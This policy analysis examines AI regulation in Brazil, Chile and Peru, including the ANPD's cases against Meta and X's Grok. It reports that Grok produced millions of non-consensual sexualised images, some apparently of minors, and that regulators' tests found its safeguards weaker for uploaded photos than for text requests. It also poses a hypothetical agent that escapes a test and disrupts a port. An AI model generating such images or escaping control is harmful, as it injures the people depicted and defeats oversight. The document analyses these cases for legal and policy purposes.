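On 22 May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide to let it train its generative AI on the text, photos and videos people post on Facebook and Instagram. The legal news site Migalhas (2024) reports that private messages were the only exception and that Meta told its European users about the change by email and notification. Brazilians did not get the same warning. According to Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*, the new policy applied in Brazil from 26 June. The consumer organisation Idec complained that day to the ANPD, the competition authority and the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) in a letter headed *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024).

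The ANPD issued a preventive order six days later, on 2 July. Such an order lets it stop a practice before it has finished investigating. It suspected four violations of the LGPD. The first was that Meta had justified the training by its "legitimate interest", a ground the LGPD does not accept for sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinion, which people's posts often contain. The ANPD also suspected that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it hard for people to object, and taken too few precautions with children's data.

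The order suspended the training in all Meta products and protected people who do not use them, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024). Protecting non-users matters because they can still appear in a friend's photos. If Meta disobeyed, it would owe R$50,000 a day, then less than US$10,000. Meta could have paid that indefinitely, but it could not easily defy a regulator in one of its largest markets. In mid-July it withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil while it negotiated.

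The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August, about two months after imposing it, because Meta had presented an acceptable compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, and to give users and non-users a simpler opt-out form. It also agreed to exclude the data of people under 18 until the ANPD reached a final decision. Once the suspension was lifted, Meta could train on the posts of adults who did not object.

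desinformante's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) calls the order legally well founded and stresses that Meta had made no strict commitment to keep children's data out of the training. Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, disagreed. He told Fortune (2024) that the ANPD had severely punished the only large technology company to announce its plans clearly and in advance, which would encourage others to say less.

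Later events partly support Lemos. The ANPD also opened an inquiry in 2024 into X's use of Brazilians' posts to train Grok, and in January 2026 it still described that inquiry as a separate open case. But the ANPD could hardly overlook a violation just because the company had announced it. It would better address the problem Lemos describes by inspecting companies that disclose less just as quickly.

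### Grok's sexual images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often generated the images, which appeared publicly on X. Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors.

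The federal deputy Erika Hilton and Idec complained to the ANPD on 14 January. Its inspectors had been testing free versions of Grok since 9 January, using photographs of a member of staff. In a technical note of 20 January, the ANPD (2026) reports that when the inspectors made a text request for a nude image of a particular person, Grok produced one but blurred it and blocked the download. The safeguards were much weaker when they uploaded a real photograph, which was the kind of request that was harming people. Grok then changed the person's clothes and put them in a sexual setting.

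The note also explains why a data protection law covers fake images. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so a synthetic picture of a real woman is her personal data even though the scene never happened. Generating the picture is therefore data processing, which needs a legal basis. X had none, since the woman did not post her holiday photo to have it turned into pornography. X's rules also banned sexual images made without consent, so she could reasonably expect that X's tool would not produce them. The same protection applies to women who have never used X.

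X remains responsible even when a user requests the image, because the image exists only through processing that X built into its network. This reasoning could apply to any model that generates content about real people. This reading of the LGPD is broad, but it follows from the law's definitions and gives the ANPD authority over a model's outputs as well as its training data.

X had already given the ANPD an assessment of Grok's risks during the separate inquiry into training data. X's safety team had rated the general risks as minimal. But the safeguards described in the assessment covered only text, because Grok could not yet generate video or audio when the ANPD asked. The assessment went out of date as Grok gained new abilities, and the ANPD learned of the consequences from the press and from complaints.

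On the same day as the note, the ANPD issued a joint recommendation with Senacon and the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF). Each relied on its own area of law. The prosecutors invoked the constitutional duty to protect children, while Senacon relied on consumers' right to safe services and on the supplier's duty to prevent harm. MPF, Senacon and ANPD asked X to do five things:

- stop Grok at once from making sexual images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission;
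- set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete the existing material;
- enforce its own rules, suspend the accounts responsible and report monthly;
- give people an effective way to complain about fake images of themselves;
- write a data protection impact report on making synthetic content from real people's photos, video and voices.

X had until 27 January to answer. The recommendation threatened sanctions but imposed none, and Idec compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". X's Brazilian subsidiary replied that a separate company, xAI, operated Grok and that the subsidiary had no technical or legal means to intervene. It also said that engineers had fixed the problem worldwide on 20 January. Dias reports that Reuters journalists who tested Grok with photographs of themselves that month got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts.

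The authorities issued binding orders on 11 February. The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to block the images in every version of Grok and to document within five business days that the measures worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The MPF demanded monthly figures on removals and suspended accounts. Indonesia had gone further in January by blocking Grok entirely, according to TRT World.

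The result is disappointing so far. In June, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that Grok was still generating and hosting pornographic fakes of celebrities and female politicians. As of early December, the authorities do not appear to have announced a final penalty against X. They can penalize a large platform when they complete a case, as the ANPD (2026) did in August when it fined TikTok R$153.7 million over its handling of children's and adolescents' data.

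The authorities acted quickly for regulators, issuing a recommendation six days after Hilton's complaint and an order four weeks after it. But Grok had made the estimated 3 million images before the complaint reached the ANPD. Even a very fast regulator will often be too late if it can act only after a product has hurt someone, because a generative model can hurt thousands of people in a day.

### A ban on the images themselves

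The government responded with two decrees on 20 May 2026. Decree 12.975 covers internet companies' duties concerning criminal content. Decree 12.976 protects women online and bans the use of AI to create or alter intimate content of other people. This ban depends on the content produced, whereas the Senate text's list of prohibited uses depends mostly on a system's purpose. A developer would therefore gain little under the decree by saying that it had built its image tool for artists. The Senate's list specifically bans tools for making child abuse material, but has no equivalent ban for fake nude images of adults.

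In August, the ANPD (2026) set out how it would monitor compliance with the new rules. It planned to get a list of risky apps from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation, and ask Google's and Apple's app stores how often Brazilians had downloaded them. It would then question the developers behind at least 95% of those downloads and finish by November. This is a sensible way to find small developers that have no office in Brazil. However, the ANPD preferred "yes" or "no" answers with a short justification, and a developer can easily claim to have safeguards. The week of tests in January produced better evidence than such answers would.

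Later that month, the Justice Ministry asked for 80 sites with AI tools for making fake nudes to be blocked (Jornal de Brasília, *Ministério pede bloqueio de 80 sites que têm ferramentas de IA*, 2026), and the ANPD suspended live streams on the chat platform Discord and said it would check other services, including ChatGPT (Panho, *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*, 2026). In late November, as reports of child sexual exploitation increased, the ANPD, the ministry and the Federal Police inspected platforms' safeguards (Jornal de Brasília, *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil*, 2026).

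### The sandbox and the sector rules

The ANPD is also using a regulatory sandbox to try to learn about AI products before they cause problems. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and runs until December. According to TozziniFreire, the three participants are Metatext, which is developing Guardion.AI, a platform for securing autonomous agents; Synapse AI, which is working on real-time railway management; and Prevvine Tecnologia, which has built a medical tool on customised language models.

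The first report, published on 2 July, is mostly about organisation. The companies set up their test environments and mapped technical and legal obstacles, and they needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre. Metatext is using synthetic data to reduce risk. Later cycles will cover digital security, so the first report has little on whether anyone can secure an agent.

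Metatext's participation is the part of the sandbox most relevant to frontier systems. It should give ANPD staff practical experience with agents, which they will need whatever Congress decides. But the sandbox does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to show the ANPD anything about the models customers use to build their agents.

The sector rules have a similar limit. The Federal Council of Medicine's Resolution 2,454/2026 makes AI a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. It also requires hospitals and clinics that develop or buy AI to set up internal governance for safety and quality. These rules help protect patients in clinics, but the council can do very little when a patient describes her symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot at home, because it has authority over doctors and medical institutions but not over foreign software companies.

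Article 40 of Anatel's Resolution 777/2025 sets out AI principles for telecommunications operators, including reliability, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and explainability. They apply when operators use AI to manage networks, detect fraud or answer customers. An operator that runs its call centre on a foreign model is responsible for the model's behaviour but can influence the developer only through their contract. A large operator may be able to negotiate for documents and some technical help, but a small one will have to accept the standard terms.

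The ANPD is also working on a rule about AI and the right to a review under Article 20 of the LGPD. A technical note (ANPD, 2025) summarises the public contributions. The rule could make this right easier to use, but a regulation cannot expand it to require model testing.

### A consumer bill made mostly of rights

On 23 June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumers and AI that would extend this approach. Deputy David Soares combined three earlier bills (PL 4089/2024, PL 5441/2025 and PL 6586/2025) into one text. Mann (2026) welcomes the rules in the headline *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth*, and the bill would give consumers several strong claims.

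Companies would have to tell consumers clearly when they are dealing with an AI system or receiving content made by one, according to TeleSíntese. They would also have to explain in plain language what their algorithms are for and how they may affect users. Consumers could ask what criteria were used in an automated decision, subject to trade secret protection. They could also appeal the decision and have a person review the result. They could ask companies to delete their personal data from databases used to train or run AI systems.

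The Recife applicant who was refused a loan would be better protected under the consumer bill than under the Senate text. The consumer bill expressly covers credit decisions and would give her, as a consumer, a right to human review whatever the software's risk tier. The LGPD does not guarantee that a person will carry out the review.

The right to deletion would help her less. The bill makes an exception for information in the credit system, provided that companies follow the consumer code and the LGPD. This is reasonable, since people would otherwise erase their unpaid debts from the records. For general-purpose models, the difficulty is technical. A developer can remove someone's posts from a training database, but a model already trained on them may still reproduce some of their content. Removing that information reliably could require retraining the model, and developers could argue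 that they don't have to because the bill refers to databases.

The bill also bans algorithmic discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and provides for audits to detect it. The audits are the main departure from a purely rights-based law, because they can protect people who never complain. But they would test for unequal treatment, so a model that gave everyone the same dangerous instructions could pass.

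A separate bill would amend the Marco Civil to say that data protection rules apply to data used by AI systems. Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that the same committee approved it in August. The bill would remove an argument developers might raise in court, that the rules don't cover such data, but the ANPD had already applied them to Meta and X.

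### Can an authority test a model or delay its release?

Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Dias that Brazilian law has no explicit duty to assess and test a system before launch. Some existing powers come close to imposing such a duty.

| Existing power | What an authority can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Impact report (LGPD, art. 38) | The company's own analysis of risks and safeguards | Covers risks from processing personal data |
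| Audits (LGPD, arts. 20 and 55-J) | An inspection of how a company handles personal data, including discrimination | Does not cover abilities unrelated to personal data |
| Preventive orders under the LGPD | Suspension of training on Brazilians' data | Needs a suspected data protection violation |
| Consumer code (arts. 10, 55 and 56) | Information from suppliers; suspension of a dangerous product or service | No approval or testing by an authority before sale |
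| Rules for the 2026 elections | A plan for reducing a chatbot's risks to the elections | Covers only elections |

The election rules show that a Brazilian authority can require a foreign developer to analyse a general-purpose system. In August 2026, X filed a compliance plan with the electoral courts (X, 2026). The plan covers Grok as well as the social network and describes measures against risks to the integrity of the vote. An authority would need a separate legal basis to demand a similar analysis of risks from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

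The ANPD's audits can also be demanding. In its 2026 *Despacho Decisório 27*, the agency reserved the right to require an independent external audit if a company's documents did not prove that it had deleted adolescents' data. It set a daily fine of about R$137,000 for noncompliance with the decision. Such an audit would cover data deletion, so the auditor would have no reason to test whether a model can write malware.

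Article 10 of the consumer code is the most promising basis for keeping a model off the market. It forbids suppliers to sell anything they know, or should know, to be highly dangerous to health or safety. Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. Senacon could argue that the laboratory knows about the danger. The code also protects bystanders harmed by a product, which would include the hospital's patients. The laboratory would answer that the danger comes from criminals, and that hospitals can use the same ability to repair their systems. A court could reasonably decide either way. Senacon would also depend on the laboratory's own findings, because it can ask for information under the code but has no clear power to order a new test.

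Data protection orders can delay a product in Brazil, as Meta's withdrawal of its AI tools showed, but they do not delay the development of more capable models. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, three weeks into the ANPD's suspension. Training the largest version had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The order controlled whose data Meta could use, and Meta had plenty from elsewhere.

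The ANPD could test Grok in January 2026 because the product was already public and the harm was easy to recognise. Its inspectors needed a free account and a colleague's photographs. To test whether an unreleased agent can break into a company's network, they would need specialists, a secure test environment and access to the model. No Brazilian law clearly obliges a developer to give them that access.

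## Chile's bill: risk tiers justified by rights

Chile's main AI bill, number 16821-19, sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers and defines the top two by what a use could do to people's fundamental rights. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced the bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies passed a much shorter version in 2025, which is now in the Senate. José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, wants to replace the bill with a different kind of law.

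The Chamber merged Boric's bill with an earlier one by a group of deputies, so there are four texts to keep apart.

| Text | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Deputies' bill (15869-19) | April 2023 | Risk tiers, with a national commission and authorisation procedures |
| Boric bill (16821-19) | May 2024 | Four tiers of use, with a technical council to help define them |
| Chamber's text | 2025 | Four tiers of use, without the council |
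| Kast substitute | 4 December 2026 | A framework law to encourage AI, with sanctions left to other statutes |

### Rights decide the tier

Article 6 of the Chamber's text defines four tiers. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) reproduce it in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a study for the public policy centre of the Catholic University of Chile. Unacceptable uses are those incompatible with fundamental rights, and nobody may distribute, market or put into service a system intended for them. High-risk uses carry a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or someone misuses it. Limited-risk uses involve smaller risks of manipulation, deception or error when a system interacts with people. All other uses count as having no evident risk.

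The bill bans social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public spaces, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. It also sets stricter duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order. Both the bans and the duties closely follow the EU's approach.

In Brazil's Senate text, a system's risk tier determines whether a person can demand an explanation. Chile's bill, from the Boric government, puts a system in a higher tier if it threatens people's rights, but gives those people no new claim against the company. Smart concludes that the bill creates no new rights but makes existing ones easier to enforce. For example, a job applicant in Santiago already has a constitutional right to equal treatment, but usually has to discover a violation and prove it. Under the bill,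 an employer using recruitment software would have to guard against discrimination from the start, and a regulator could check whether it had.

The applicant could not use the bill to make the employer explain its decision. Smart observes that the bill treats explainability and the chance to contest a result as technical conditions that a system must meet. For her own claims, she would rely on Law 21.719, the 2024 data protection law, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It lets people object to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Where the law allows such a decision anyway, they can get an explanation and have a human review it. The two could work well together, since the AI bill would make companies keep the records that people need for claims under the data protection law.

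Fundamental rights are a broad test. Chile's constitution protects life, physical integrity, health, property and an environment free of pollution, so a system that could poison a town's water would clearly threaten them. But deputies seem to have narrowed the bill's definition of high risk. According to Smart, the Boric bill's definition also covered harm to consumers, whereas article 6 now mentions only fundamental rights. A shopping assistant that steered customers towards overpriced insurance would probably have been high risk in 2024, but under the Chamber's text someone would first have to identify which fundamental right it threatened.

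### What companies would have to do

The Boric bill gave operators of high-risk systems seven duties, modelled on those in the EU AI Act:

- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- control the quality of its data;
- keep technical documentation;
- log its operation;
- make it transparent to the people who use it;
- let humans supervise it;
- make it accurate, robust and secure.

Limited-risk systems mainly had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine.

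Article 4 adds principles for all AI systems. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation of the bill, lists human oversight, privacy, transparency and explainability, fairness, technical safety, and social welfare. The most unusual principle was in article 4(f) of the Boric bill. Smart reports that it required people to develop and use AI in a "sustainable and respectful" way and to assess its long-term effects on democracy and nature. The principle could cover a chatbot's influence on elections or the water a data centre consumes, neither of which fits easily into a list of high-risk uses. However, a principle is hard to enforce without a specific duty. Amunátegui and colleagues complain that several of the bill's principles lack practical content and would not help a judge settle a dispute.

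The bill entered the Chamber of Deputies with 32 permanent articles and left with 18, after the government had amended it five times. The deputies also weakened its institutions. In May 2024 the government had announced that a technical advisory council would define the risk levels, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), but the Chamber removed the council. A company would therefore decide its own system's risk tier, and the regulator could disagree later.

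Self-classification takes little work, and for most systems the right tier is obvious. The announcement contrasted an algorithm designed to influence emotions with one that recommends music. But, as in Brazil, companies have an incentive to choose a low tier. Experts consulted on the bill in 2024 also predicted that companies without the money to comply would not declare that they used AI.

The regulator would be the new data protection agency created by Law 21.719. The agency would have to build up its data protection and AI work at the same time, and critics told deputies that the bill gave it broad new powers without a clear budget increase.

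The maximum fine is 20,000 UTM (a monthly tax unit), or about US$1.4 million at December 2026 values. That might bankrupt a Chilean start-up but would be negligible for OpenAI or Google. The EU avoids this problem by raising its maximum fine with a company's worldwide turnover. An order to stop offering a system in Chile would matter more to a large foreign developer than the fine.

### The deputies' bill and permission before release

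Eight deputies filed Bill 15869-19 on 24 April 2023. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024) lists them as two independents and members of the Communist, Socialist, Christian Democratic and Radical parties and the populist Party of the People. Smart says that they included politicians from the centre-right and far right, but the *Ficha* lists no far-right party.

The preamble of their bill, the *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), also calls for legislation that protects people from violations of their fundamental rights. The bill was based on the EU's regulation, which was then still a proposal. It would go further than that proposal by creating a National AI Commission and procedures for authorising AI systems, according to the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026).

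Under prior authorisation, a company needs a public body's approval before it can offer a product, as with new medicines. The company has to produce the evidence, and if the evidence is poor or late, the product stays off the market. Under the other Latin American laws and bills discussed so far, a company can release its system first, and the authority then has to find a violation. In Brazil's case against X, for example, the authorities acted only after Grok had made the sexualised images. A commission with the power to refuse permission could have asked before release what Grok did with a photograph of a real person.

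Despite this advantage, the deputies' version would have been hard to run. AI includes spam filters and stock forecasts as well as frontier systems, and a commission that had to examine even a fraction of these would soon have a long backlog. Companies might release products late in Chile, a country of about 20 million people, or not at all. For a general-purpose model, the commission would also have to decide which uses it was approving and whether approval still applied after an update.

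Prior authorisation makes more sense for a few very capable models. Only a handful of companies train them, so the commission would receive few applications, and it could ask for the test results that the developers already prepare for European regulators. A capability trigger would determine which models the commission examines. But if the commission refused authorisation, the developer could still release the model elsewhere, and Chileans could download it if its weights were public.

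The merged text has no such procedure. Amunátegui and colleagues report that the science ministry under Boric insisted that the bill required no prior authorisation, and that companies with high-risk uses would have to show compliance afterwards. The ministry was responding to companies that feared delays, but it also gave up the only provision in either bill that would have let a Chilean authority stop a dangerous system before release.

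### Which tier a chatbot belongs in

The Chamber's text classifies uses and has no separate tier, duties or computation threshold for general-purpose models. Amunátegui and colleagues say the text's design ignores the technical reality of foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. The law would still apply to these models. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), the official message that introduced the Boric bill, broadly defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers content, predictions, recommendations or decisions from the information it receives.

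A general-purpose chatbot would most likely be limited risk under article 6, because it interacts with people and can mislead them. Its developer would mainly have to make clear that it is a machine. Using the same model to help a hospital plan operations would be high risk, while using it to sort a company's invoices would pose no evident risk. Amunátegui and colleagues similarly compare a customer service chatbot with one that assists in surgery.

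These answers make sense for the hospital and the company, but they give the developer the lightest duties because it offers the model for no particular use. If its newest model could find and exploit flaws in the software that controls a power grid, the ban on systems intended for unacceptable uses would still not apply, because the developer does not intend anyone to attack a grid.

The regulator's best argument would rest on Article 6's reference to improper use. The article treats a use as high risk if it presents a significant risk to fundamental rights, "especially" when the system fails or someone uses it improperly. A model that could help criminals cut off a city's electricity fits that description, even if its developer never intended that use. The tier covers only safety components and "autonomous" AI systems, but that condition is easy to meet. The Spanish word *autónomos* may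 just mean systems sold on their own, and an agent that works without supervision would qualify on either reading.

If the regulator won this argument, every very capable model would be high risk for all purposes, even homework and translation. The developer could reply that article 6 classifies uses and that offering a chatbot to the public is a limited-risk use. That is the more natural reading of a law built around uses. Congress would need to add a rule about capabilities if it wanted very capable models to be high risk for every use.

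### Tests and incidents

Chile's text may cover a laboratory's internal tests more clearly than Brazil's does. Article 6 defines "use" to include the development, testing and validation of AI systems as well as their sale. Article 3 defines an incident as the use of an AI system that leads to any of five kinds of harm:

- a death or serious damage to someone's health;
- serious disruption of public utilities or critical infrastructure;
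- a violation of fundamental rights;
- damage to a person, property or the environment;
- an infringement of copyright.

Together, these definitions would cover an agent that escaped from a test and disabled a Chilean port. The test would count as a "use" and the disruption as an incident, even if the laboratory had not yet released the agent. In the EU, lawyers are still arguing about whether the law covers the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic.

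There are two reasons for doubt. First, the Boric bill exempted research, testing and development done before a system went on the market, except for tests in real conditions. If the exemption is still in the merged text, it conflicts with the definition of use, and a court would have to choose between them. Second, the law may not apply to the laboratory at all. The Boric bill covered foreign providers if people used their systems' output in Chile, but CNN Chile describes the current bill as applying to Chilean companies and to foreign ones domiciled in Chile. If that summary is exact, a Californian laboratory without a Chilean office would have no duties under the law, though its Chilean customers would.

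The bill's list of incidents also mixes minor and severe harms. A chatbot that reproduced a song lyric without permission would cause an incident, and so would one that helped shut down a hospital. The experts consulted in 2024 considered the procedure for serious incidents inadequate and asked for explicit criteria. Without them, an agency with a small staff could spend its time on copyright complaints.

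### What critics said about the tiers

The Chamber's committee heard more than 35 companies, public bodies, academics and civil society organisations in 2023 and 2024. Amazon thought the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad. The Latin American Internet Association, an industry group, warned of paperwork and legal uncertainty. Chile's Transparency Council, a public body, objected that the obligations would involve long approvals that could not keep up with the technology. The ministry's assurance that nobody would need prior authorisation addresses the objection about approvals but not Amazon's concern about definitions, because a company that has to classify its own systems needs precise definitions even more than one that can wait for an official decision.

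Amunátegui and colleagues want to drop the risk tiers. They compare a general AI law to a "framework law of electricity", arguing that the danger depends on how people use the technology. The comparison weakens their argument, because Chile has a general electricity law covering the companies that generate and distribute power as well as the safety of installations. Regulating a general technology at its source is normal when failures there affect everyone.

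Their own proposal does something similar. It would leave uses of AI to sector regulators but set minimum technical standards for how developers build and train any model, whatever its purpose. Developers certified as complying with an international standard would be legally presumed to have been careful, and courts would decide on damages if a model caused harm. They also criticise the bill for ignoring the risk that an attacker could corrupt a model by manipulating its training data before anyone builds a product on it.

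This would suit general-purpose models better than article 6 does, because the duties would fall on the developer. But it relies on lawsuits after the harm, and the study concedes that when digital technology causes small losses to many people, they rarely sue. General risk-management standards might also miss a dangerous capability, so a company could follow every procedure and still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital.

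The study is less reliable on frontier models. It states that no model had reached the EU's computation threshold in 2024, but Meta's Llama 3.1 had.

Rights-focused critics think the bill offers too little to the person affected. Smart points to the missing entitlements and the lack of public participation. The Transparency Council found the transparency and explainability provisions insufficient, and Amunátegui and colleagues note that the tiers give an injured consumer no means of redress. Supporters can reply that the data protection law and the civil courts already provide remedies, which new ones might contradict. That reply is good for automated decisions about individuals, which Law 21.719 covers, but weaker for harm from a chatbot's advice, which may have nothing to do with personal data.

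Deputies are willing to create new rights when the harm is easy to picture. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in general, with 128 votes in favour, a separate bill on deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity" (Cooperativa, *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA*, 2026).

### The Kast government's substitute

Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, called the Boric bill "incongruous" in August 2026 and announced that the government would replace it entirely. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill's European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, and looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which encourage investment. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reports that by October she was planning a more flexible law that would have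 no risk categories and would allow development, testing and experimentation "at all levels".

She argues that Chile will be a passenger if it only watches others build the technology. In an interview with Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, she accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training to address this, but said that fear paralyses people. Experts who spoke to Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

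Some of the resistance came from inside the government. The finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology companies deduct the full cost of their investments immediately.

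The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the substitute, but it never came. In November the committee voted unanimously in favour of legislating on the existing text and set a preliminary deadline of 4 December for amendments. In 2023 the same committee had thought Chile was not ready for a framework law on AI. A vote on the idea of legislating does not commit senators to the bill's risk tiers, so those who want a much lighter law could support it too.

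The government filed its substitute on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state's use of AI, and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. The use of copyrighted works and the tax incentives are still open for debate. Lincolao says the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

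The Chamber's text already required no authorisation from companies, so the more important change concerns sanctions. Banks and hospitals would still have regulators with expertise in their sectors, but a developer of general-purpose models has no sector regulator in Chile, so the authorities would have to rely on general statutes such as consumer and data protection law. Brazil's authorities have shown that such laws can work against a foreign developer, but mostly after harm has occurred. If the substitute also drops the risk categories, as Lincolao planned in October, a threat to fundamental rights would no longer place a system in a stricter tier, and the improper-use clause that might have covered frontier systems would disappear.

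The Senate has not yet decided between the two texts. If it adopts the substitute, the bill goes back to the Chamber, which passed the tiers in 2025. If deputies reject the Senate's changes, a joint committee would have to negotiate a compromise.

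## Peru's law: promotion first, risk tiers added by regulation

Peru already has roughly the kind of law that Chile's government wants. Law 31814 of July 2023 promotes AI and contains no penalties. In September 2025 the executive issued an implementing regulation that bans some uses, creates a high-risk tier and imposes duties on companies. Ministries, banks and large private hospitals now have to follow it, while Brazil's much more detailed bill is still pending in the Chamber.

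### What Congress passed in 2023

Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) has five articles and a list of six principles. Its purpose is to promote AI as part of the country's digital transformation, "privileging the person and respect for human rights", and it doesn't mention human rights anywhere else.

The law's six principles are risk-based safety standards, broad participation in policy debates, internet governance, a digital society, ethical development and privacy. The first promotes a risk-based approach but sets no tiers, and none gives individuals a right they can claim. Article 4 makes the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (SGTD), part of the prime minister's office, responsible for both promoting AI and supervising it. Article 5 comes closest to addressing frontier risks by requiring the SGTD to tell Congress's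 intelligence committee immediately if it identifies a serious threat to national cybersecurity.

Smart criticizes the law for invoking human rights without enforcement mechanisms or institutional oversight. He is right about enforcement. The law does name the SGTD as supervisor, but gives it no specific powers over companies.

### The tiers in the regulation

Congress gave the executive 90 working days to write the regulation, and the executive took more than two years. The official gazette published Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM on 9 September 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The full text, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, sorts uses into prohibited, high risk and acceptable risk. Article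 23 prohibits systems intended for:

- deceiving or manipulating people so as to impair their decisions;
- autonomous lethal force in civilian settings;
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or disproportionately affects fundamental rights;
- inferring traits such as race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data, or scoring people with discriminatory results;
- real-time biometric identification to categorise people in public spaces, with exceptions;
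- predicting from someone's profile or personality that they will commit a crime.

The biometric exceptions are wide, letting police use the technology in preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, including aggravated robbery, extortion and illegal mining. CELE's *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a critique from a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires, objects that the decree doesn't require a judge's authorisation and warns that police could use the technology to identify protesters. Brazil's Senate text requires a judge's approval when police use real-time identification to gather evidence. CELE also considers the manipulation ban too vague, because it might cover targeted political advertising or a chatbot that argues for a position.

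The high-risk list in article 24 covers managing critical national assets such as energy and water, assessing schoolchildren, hiring and dismissing workers, allocating social programmes, evaluating credit, and deciding access to healthcare. It also includes medical screening and diagnosis, as well as inferring emotions at work or school, a use the EU mostly bans.

Credit is on the high-risk list unless the system only detects fraud, so a loan applicant in Lima is in a clearer position than the one in Recife. If a high-risk system's decisions affect human rights, article 25 requires the company to explain the main criteria and factors to the affected users. The regulation defines high-risk uses by their danger to fundamental rights, so a bank would have a weak argument that refusing a loan affects no human right. The applicant gets no express right to contest the refusal or have a person review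 it.

### Who has duties, and from when

A company that develops or deploys a high-risk system must tell users in advance what the system is for, what it does and what kinds of decisions it can make. The company must also keep a record of how the system works, its data sources, the logic of its algorithm and its expected social and ethical effects. If the system's decisions could significantly affect people in areas such as health, education, justice or finance, trained staff must be able to stop, correct or overrule it.

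Public bodies must do an impact assessment, but private companies can choose whether to do one, and the SGTD can only encourage them by offering recognition. Public bodies must also audit a system's security before using it and publish the source code of systems paid for with public money. CELE says the state has no transparency duties equivalent to those of companies, but the decree's timetable expressly applies article 25 to public bodies.

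The bans have applied since January 2026. The other duties arrive in stages.

| Who | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Private uses in health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | September 2026 |
| Private uses in transport, commerce and labour | September 2027 |
| Private uses in production, agriculture, energy and mining | September 2028 |
| All other private uses | September 2029 |
| Small firms; microenterprises | September 2027; September 2028 |
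| National executive, Congress, courts and autonomous bodies | September 2026 |
| Social health insurance, regional governments, public universities and state companies | September 2027 |
| Larger municipalities | September 2028 |
| Smaller municipalities | Optional |

Phasing in the duties gives firms time to prepare, but the order of some deadlines is odd. Managing the power grid is the first use on the high-risk list, yet private energy companies have until 2028 to comply. Read literally, the timetable also requires a small mining contractor to comply a year before a mining multinational.

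### An authority that refers cases

The SGTD can demand information, send recommendations and technical alerts, and issue binding opinions on how to interpret the rules. Companies can ask it whether a system is prohibited or high risk. Anyone can report a violation online, and the SGTD passes cases that affect fundamental rights to the competent authority. People who believe AI has harmed them can also complain directly to bodies such as the consumer and competition agency (Indecopi), the data protection authority or the cybercrime police.

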